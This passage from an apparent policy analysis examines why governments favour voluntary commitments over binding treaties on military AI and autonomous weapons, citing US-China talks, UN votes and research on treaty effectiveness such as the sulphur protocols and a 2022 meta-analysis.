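Landmines offer a clearer example of rivalry. In 2025 five democracies, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, began leaving the binding treaty that bans them, because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. They could hardly have been protecting a powerful landmine industry from early losses, since the treaty had banned production for years.

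Governments sometimes support binding rules despite their rivalries. Pakistan was among the first countries to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, while its rival India voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution. A country that expects to fall behind in an arms race may gain more from a treaty than one that expects to lead, so we should expect the leaders in a technology to resist limits most strongly and some of their weaker rivals to support limits.

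### Whether anyone could check compliance

Two drones may look identical even though one waits for a person to approve each attack and the other does not. The difference can lie entirely in the software, which an army could change after an inspection. Investigators might also struggle to establish whether anyone had approved a strike.

In a hypothetical example, investigators examine 1,000 drone strikes, 50 of which had no human approval. They correctly identify 30 of those 50 (60%) but wrongly flag 95 of the other 950 (10%), so only 24% of their accusations are right. A government that broke a rule requiring human approval could then plausibly deny it, while one that followed the rule might still face frequent accusations.

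This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty would restrain a determined cheat, but it is a weaker explanation for why governments have not signed one. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections either, yet the United States, Russia and China all joined it. Blinding lasers were probably much less valuable to them than autonomous weapons are, and a government will tolerate more doubt about its rivals when it is giving up less.

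If verification were the main objection, opponents of a treaty could propose inspections or records of human approvals, or accept duties that need neither. The Pentagon's 2023 directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so a treaty that repeated this phrase would require little change from the United States. It would still take away some of the country's freedom, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but not a treaty, without consulting another government. This is one of the few points in the talks where governments may be objecting to the legal form itself.

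### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Governments have also tried declarations. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on the responsible use of military AI, and the United States launched its own political declaration.

| Declaration | Support | Main content | Position of the two leading AI powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Responsible use in line with international law | United States and China endorsed it |
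| US political declaration, November 2023 | More than 50 countries in time | Senior oversight, testing and the ability to switch systems off | China did not endorse it |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Human involvement, including control over nuclear weapons | United States endorsed it, China did not |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | Human responsibility and clear chains of command | Neither endorsed it |

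All four were voluntary, so legal form cannot explain why support changed. China dropped out after the first summit, although its leaders did not face competitive elections. The United States endorsed the Seoul text under Joe Biden and declined the A Coruña text under Donald Trump. This fits the part of Battaglini and Harstad's theory in which the parties behave differently in office. However, the declaration included no sanctions, and there is little evidence that either president used it to win votes.

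In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. Unlike premise 5, his explanation covers why governments refuse voluntary texts as well as binding ones.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024. That November, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was voluntary and appeared shallow to outsiders, since neither country was known to be planning to give up that control.

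Xiao (2026) explains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that no further official dialogue had taken place when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a new one. After the two met again in Washington that September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

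China's statement also mentioned the channel and the November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. During the talks, Xi said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The summit produced no binding agreement on AI.

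A communication channel suits two governments that distrust each other. Neither has to reveal what its models can do or give up any capability, and each benefits if the other calls to explain a malfunction before it is mistaken for an attack. Neither gains much by secretly breaking such an arrangement, so verification matters far less than it would for limits on AI. Rivalry and the difficulty of verifying such limits together explain why the channel was the part they could agree on.

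The evidence for credit-seeking is mixed. The September summit came less than six weeks before the American midterm elections, when a leader might want a prominent announcement. But the White House released its list of results late on a Friday night, an unusual choice for a government seeking attention. The summit had already received plenty of attention, though.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He presented this as a major achievement of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,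 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, so the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's statement.

As Bessent described the promise, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A general who orders an attack and then lets a thousand drones choose their own targets would satisfy that. The rules under discussion in Geneva would have covered individual weapons, but that same week American diplomats opposed making them binding.

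Premise 1 explains why Bessent was eager to claim credit, but the next national election was two years away and Trump could not stand in it. The United States was also still competing with China over AI. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with that view has a reason to avoid binding limits on AI, whether or not voters would reward it for accepting them.

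### The UN panel and a divided vote

The UN's main work on civilian AI is also voluntary. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to nonmilitary uses. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without telling governments what to do. The dialogue brings governments together with companies and researchers, and held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

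In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the experts on a panel meant to reduce uncertainty about AI's risks. The United States and Paraguay voted against. American officials said the UN was exceeding its role. Because they objected to who would do the work, a better understanding of the risks might not make them more willing to sign a binding treaty.

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, although Russian reports give 42. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, but even its approval would create no legal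 duty to regulate AI.

The objections were mostly about process. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies.

Ireland and New Zealand objected to a voluntary text only days after proposing negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia had resisted binding rules on weapons it was developing, then sponsored a resolution that left out military AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

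Russia behaved much as premise 5 describes, seeking credit for a voluntary commitment while avoiding a burdensome binding one. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. He was appealing largely to developing countries rather than to Russian voters. A government can evidently want credit from abroad for a voluntary text even when it has little to fear from its own voters, so the preference for pledges need not come from elections.

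### China's support for rules made at the UN

China was among the 79 countries that voted for the resolution, along with Brazil, Egypt and India, according to Govorit Moskva's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*. It has also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither shows that China would accept binding rules, and it has other reasons to support the UN.

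Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven prominent international efforts on AI governance. China can win these countries' support by offering them a say, and it has more influence at the UN than in the G7, which excludes it. China also risks little by calling for global rules while the United States opposes them, because nobody expects such rules to take effect soon.

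China has given only limited support to a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop after launch, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban.

Joining a binding treaty also does not guarantee that China will accept how others apply it. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, then rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. But it has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it sometimes accepts demanding obligations on military matters.

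Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that China would accept binding limits on AI. If a willing China had a 95% chance of supporting UN-centred rules and an unwilling one had an 80% chance, seeing that support should raise the estimate only to about 34%. An offer to admit inspectors to Chinese data centres would be much better evidence. If a willing government had a 50% chance of making that offer and an unwilling one had a 5% chance, the estimate would rise from 30% to about 81%.

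## Whether binding treaties achieve more than voluntary commitments

There is only limited evidence that binding treaties do more good than voluntary pledges, though critics who accuse leaders of choosing pledges for political reasons usually assume they do. Kyoto's targets modestly cut members' domestic emissions but may have moved some abroad, and researchers still disagree about whether the tobacco convention reduced smoking. Voluntary commitments have not clearly done better. AI companies, for example, scored only slightly above half on average for their White House pledges. The two are hard to compare fairly because governments decide at the same time what form an agreement takes, how much it requires, and whether to join it.

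### Why high compliance can be misleading

By the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had concluded that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes breaches. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, weak administration or social and economic change, and recommended technical help and openness rather than sanctions.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that compliance figures cannot show whether treaties change what states do, because states choose which treaties to make. They compared the problem to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less can avoid making more mistakes by switching to easier music. States likewise avoid treaties they expect to break, so nearly perfect compliance may mean only that the treaties required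 little that states would not have done anyway.

Suppose five countries would cut pollution by 25% without any treaty, and five others would cut it by 5%. An easy treaty requires a 20% cut, and only the first five join. All ten join a demanding treaty that requires a 40% cut, but five of them break it and cut by only 15%.

| | Members that comply | Average cut by all ten countries | Effect of the treaty |
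|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | 15% | – |
| Easy treaty | 5 of 5 | 15% | None |
| Demanding treaty | 5 of 10 | 27.5% | 12.5 points |

Every member complies with the easy treaty, but the treaty doesn't change what any of them do. A researcher who compared members with non-members would find a 20-point gap and might wrongly attribute all of it to the treaty.

Downs and colleagues also modelled two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5% will hold if the punishment lasts two periods. Larger reductions need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even a permanent punishment could sustain a reduction of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but larger reductions need stronger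 enforcement whatever the exact figures are.

Arms control gave them examples of shallow treaties. SALT II, for instance, would have let the two sides' nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they made deeper commitments. Under the old system, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling, but under the World Trade Organization, which opened in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. (The United States has since blocked appointments to the organisation's appeal body, which lets a losing government stall a ruling by appealing.)

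Some deep agreements have worked without penalties. The START treaty of 1991 cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues accepted that such cases exist, but doubted that START was as deep as it looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing. The Washington Naval Treaty was among the most ambitious arms agreements ever made and one of the most frequently broken. The United States, for example, built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The treaty may still have restrained navies more than a less ambitious agreement that everyone obeyed would have.

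The selection problem is probably worse for voluntary commitments than for binding treaties. A government that writes its own pledge can promise exactly what it already plans to do, so a good record of keeping pledges is even weaker evidence that the pledges changed anything.

### The sulphur protocols

The same problem arose in European agreements on acid rain. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, 21 governments bound themselves to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993, and all of them did. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign.

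*When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) reports that most West European governments had committed to large reductions by 1983, before negotiators had written any protocol. France supported a cut after calculating that its nuclear power programme would deliver one anyway.

Battaglini and Harstad list three studies that found no effect from the Helsinki Protocol or its successor, the Oslo Protocol of 1994, and a fourth that found no net environmental benefit from the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999. Earlier researchers had credited Helsinki with extra emission reductions. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) were among those who disagreed, stressing in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that countries had chosen whether to take part.

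The question is still open. A later analysis, summarised by the London School of Economics, used worldwide emissions data to estimate what would have happened if countries had not ratified. It found that the Helsinki Protocol and two later protocols, on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, led to sizeable reductions. This method is better than simply comparing members with non-members, but it may not account for plans that have not yet affected emissions. If a country already had a nuclear reactor under construction, for example, the estimate could attribute the reactor's emission cuts to the treaty.

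### What 224 studies of treaties found

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and others in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of these studies reported enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

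*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance generally had the effects governments intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only one of the four design features examined that was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. These findings count against the Paris Agreement's reliance on transparency, and against Chayes and Chayes's view that transparency and dispute resolution secure compliance better than sanctions do.

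*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the study plan published in advance, included comparisons by policy area and by enforcement, so the result on enforcement is unlikely to have come from searching the data for patterns. However, the plan counted "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, whereas the final analysis put transparency in a separate category.

There are reasons to be cautious about the main conclusion. The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 that exist, and researchers may have chosen to study the famous ones. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that some of the treaties may lack good studies.

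The studies measured everything from child labour to trade flows, so the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This score depends on how precisely a study measured an effect as well as on how large the effect was. A treaty that improves an outcome by 2% with a standard error of 0.5 points has a z-statistic of 4, while one that improves an outcome by 20% with a standard error of 10 points has a z-statistic of only 2. Trade economists often have more data than human rights researchers, which could explain part of the difference between policy areas.

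The most surprising finding was that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and then ignore them. But every UN member except the United States has joined this convention, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members. Chilton and Posner (2018) had already warned in *Treaties and Human Rights* that studies which ignore long-term trends can credit human rights treaties with improvements they did not cause. The same mistake could make a treaty look harmful.

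Studies that measured change from the signing of a treaty found the largest effects, those that measured it from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured it from entry into force found none, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He and Poirier conclude that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the law does. If they are right, a voluntary commitment could have much of the same effect without ratification. But governments may also sign when they have already started to change course, as they did on sulphur, in which case neither the signature nor the law had much effect.

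The synthesis shows that making an agreement binding does not by itself guarantee results. It did not include voluntary commitments, so it cannot show whether treaties do better or worse than pledges.

### How much aspirational goals achieve

Some treaties contain goals that their members have no legal duty to meet, such as the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. Benveniste and colleagues searched 696 environmental agreements and found specific, ambitious goals in 204. Of these, 111 also set binding targets for the same purpose, and the other 93 relied on the goal alone. The researchers grouped the 93 by subject, set aside purely local problems and studied the remaining eight cases in detail.

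In five cases, including fisheries, desertification and climate policy before Paris, the study found no sign that the goal had led governments to make costly changes. In a sixth, oil pollution from tankers, governments did change their rules, but mainly because of American pressure and a series of oil spills. The goal could have made a difference only for ozone and acid rain, and even there it probably just strengthened an existing coalition.

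The ozone agreement is better evidence for aspirational goals. The Montreal Protocol at first required governments only to halve CFC use, but its preamble named the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective. Britain opposed a complete phase-out in December 1987, but in March 1989 it hosted a conference where governments agreed that a ban should be the final aim. Campaigners used the goal to press for an early date. In the meantime, however, scientists had reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, so Britain might have changed its mind without the goal.

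The test was hard for voluntary commitments to pass because several of the goals, such as the aim to "combat desertification", were vague despite the search for specific ones. A pledge with a number, a date and a named government responsible for it might do better.

In 2010 the World Health Assembly adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from hiring doctors and nurses away from countries that were short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports interviews with officials and other informed people in four rich countries, eleven months and four years after the code was adopted. Both times, most said it had led to no significant change in policy. The infant formula code was also voluntary, but most countries wrote at least part of it into law, perhaps because it had a determined campaign behind it.

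### Two voluntary texts with different futures

A voluntary commitment may also matter more than its immediate effects suggest if it leads to a treaty, or less if it prevents one. *Ersatz Treaties* (Swaine, 2012) considers whether other mechanisms compete with treaties, complement them or come before them. Commitments on hazardous chemicals and forests illustrate two of these possibilities.

In 1989 the UN's food and environment agencies added a procedure called "prior informed consent" to their voluntary guidelines on trade in chemicals. When governments banned or severely restricted a pesticide or industrial chemical, the agencies sent information about it to importing countries. Each importing government then said whether it would accept shipments, and exporting governments were supposed to make their companies respect the answer.

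At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments raised the possibility of making this procedure binding. They negotiated the Rotterdam Convention between 1996 and 1998, and it entered into force in 2004. Officials kept the voluntary procedure running until then, so they already had national contacts, forms and a list of chemicals when the treaty began.

The Rotterdam Convention was fairly easy to accept because it bans nothing. Governments can still import a listed chemical, and the main new burden on exporters is a legal duty to respect a refusal. Even so, adding a chemical to the list requires consensus, and a few countries have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos since 2006. Members also took until 2019 to agree on a procedure for dealing with breaches. Making the voluntary system binding therefore changed its legal form well before it added much enforcement.

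The G7 governments called for a forest convention in 1990, but developing countries led by Malaysia and India objected that it would limit their control over their own land. At Rio, governments settled for the Forest Principles, formally titled a "non-legally binding authoritative statement". They spent the next fifteen years discussing a treaty in several UN bodies. By the late 1990s Malaysia had come to support one, but the United States had turned against it. In 2007 governments adopted another nonbinding text.

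The chemicals guidelines gave officials a procedure to carry out, which a treaty could adopt, while the Forest Principles mostly described how governments should think about forests. Customs officers can also check a chemical shipment at the border, whereas a forest rule would apply to land deep inside a country. Most importantly, importers of chemicals gained information and exporters gained a single system, while countries with large forests expected to give up income without enough compensation. Among the voluntary AI commitments, the Hiroshima code's reporting scheme is closer to the chemicals procedure, and the summit declarations to the Forest Principles.

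The Forest Principles cannot have done much to displace a treaty in 1992, because the countries that mattered most would have refused to sign one. The later talks are more likely to have displaced one, since governments that opposed a treaty could point to a UN forum that was already discussing forests. Opponents of binding rules evidently hope that voluntary commitments will displace treaties. Tobacco companies had that hope when they offered their own marketing standards, but the offer did not stop the tobacco treaty.

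### How often pledges become treaties

These are only two cases, and they are well known because of their outcomes. To measure how often voluntary commitments become binding, researchers would need a complete list of declarations, including the forgotten ones, and nobody keeps such a list.

Looking only at successful treaties makes voluntary commitments seem more likely to become treaties than they are. Suppose governments make 100 voluntary commitments and 20 treaties, and 10 of the treaties grew out of voluntary commitments. Half of the treaties began as voluntary commitments, but only 10% of the voluntary commitments became treaties.

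In four of the eight cases that Benveniste and colleagues studied (ozone, acid rain, oil pollution and climate change), governments adopted binding limits within two to six years of an agreement containing the goal. But all eight cases began with a binding convention that already had members and regular meetings, so a declaration without such a convention would probably lead to binding limits less often.

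A voluntary text can also become the basis for a treaty when circumstances change. Governments could adopt binding conventions so soon after the Chernobyl accident partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in the previous two years. Without the accident, those guidelines might have remained voluntary. The successful cases seem to share a workable text, a change in what governments stood to gain, and costs that the main exporters or polluters could accept.

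### Separating legal form from enforcement, monitoring and money

Treaties differ from pledges in several ways besides being legally binding, so a difference in results may have little to do with legal force. Suppose treaties with sanctions reduce pollution by 20%, and treaties without sanctions reduce it by 4%, the same as pledges. If half of all treaties have sanctions, the average treaty reduces pollution by 12%, three times as much as the average pledge. But making a pledge binding without adding sanctions would not reduce pollution any further.

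The treaty on pollution from ships included two binding rules for oil tankers. One limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, and the other required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Shipowners complied almost completely with the equipment rule, although the tanks were expensive, while illegal discharges continued. Because both rules were binding, legal form is unlikely to explain the difference. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, but there may be nobody watching when it discharges oil at night. President Carter had also threatened to require the equipment on every tanker entering American ports, so an owner who ignored the rule risked losing access to a large market.

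Trade agreements are easier to enforce mainly because of their members' incentives, not their wording. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has an interest in whether the others comply. A government has no similar stake in how another treats its own citizens. This may be why trade and finance treaties in the 2022 synthesis worked whether or not they had formal enforcement. Countries also tend to make trade agreements with partners they already want to trade with, so the selection problem applies here too.

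Binding agreements do not always bring stricter monitoring. The International Health Regulations are binding, but governments mainly report on their own preparedness, and critics routinely question those reports. The outside evaluations meant to correct this are voluntary, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*.

Governments sometimes fail to comply with treaties because they lack money. By 2010 more than 100 of the 186 members of the main treaty on plant pests had not begun to submit required reports. Many, especially in Africa, lacked trained staff and laboratories, which sanctions would not have supplied. The 2022 synthesis did not test financial help as a design feature, so its finding that only enforcement worked does not rule out such help as an alternative.

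Making a commitment legally binding may increase public support for complying with it. In several American survey studies, arguments based on international law or norms moved opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points, according to a review by Chilton. Studies in other countries had more mixed results, with some backlash where international law was already a political issue. Because the arguments included norms as well as law, the range does not measure how much more support a binding commitment gets than a voluntary one.

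A treaty can also help a government that already wants to act. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* points to Uruguay, which Philip Morris took to an investment tribunal over its rules on cigarette packets. Uruguay won in 2016. The tobacco convention was central to its defence, even though Uruguay's health warnings covered 80% of the packet, far more than the convention requires.
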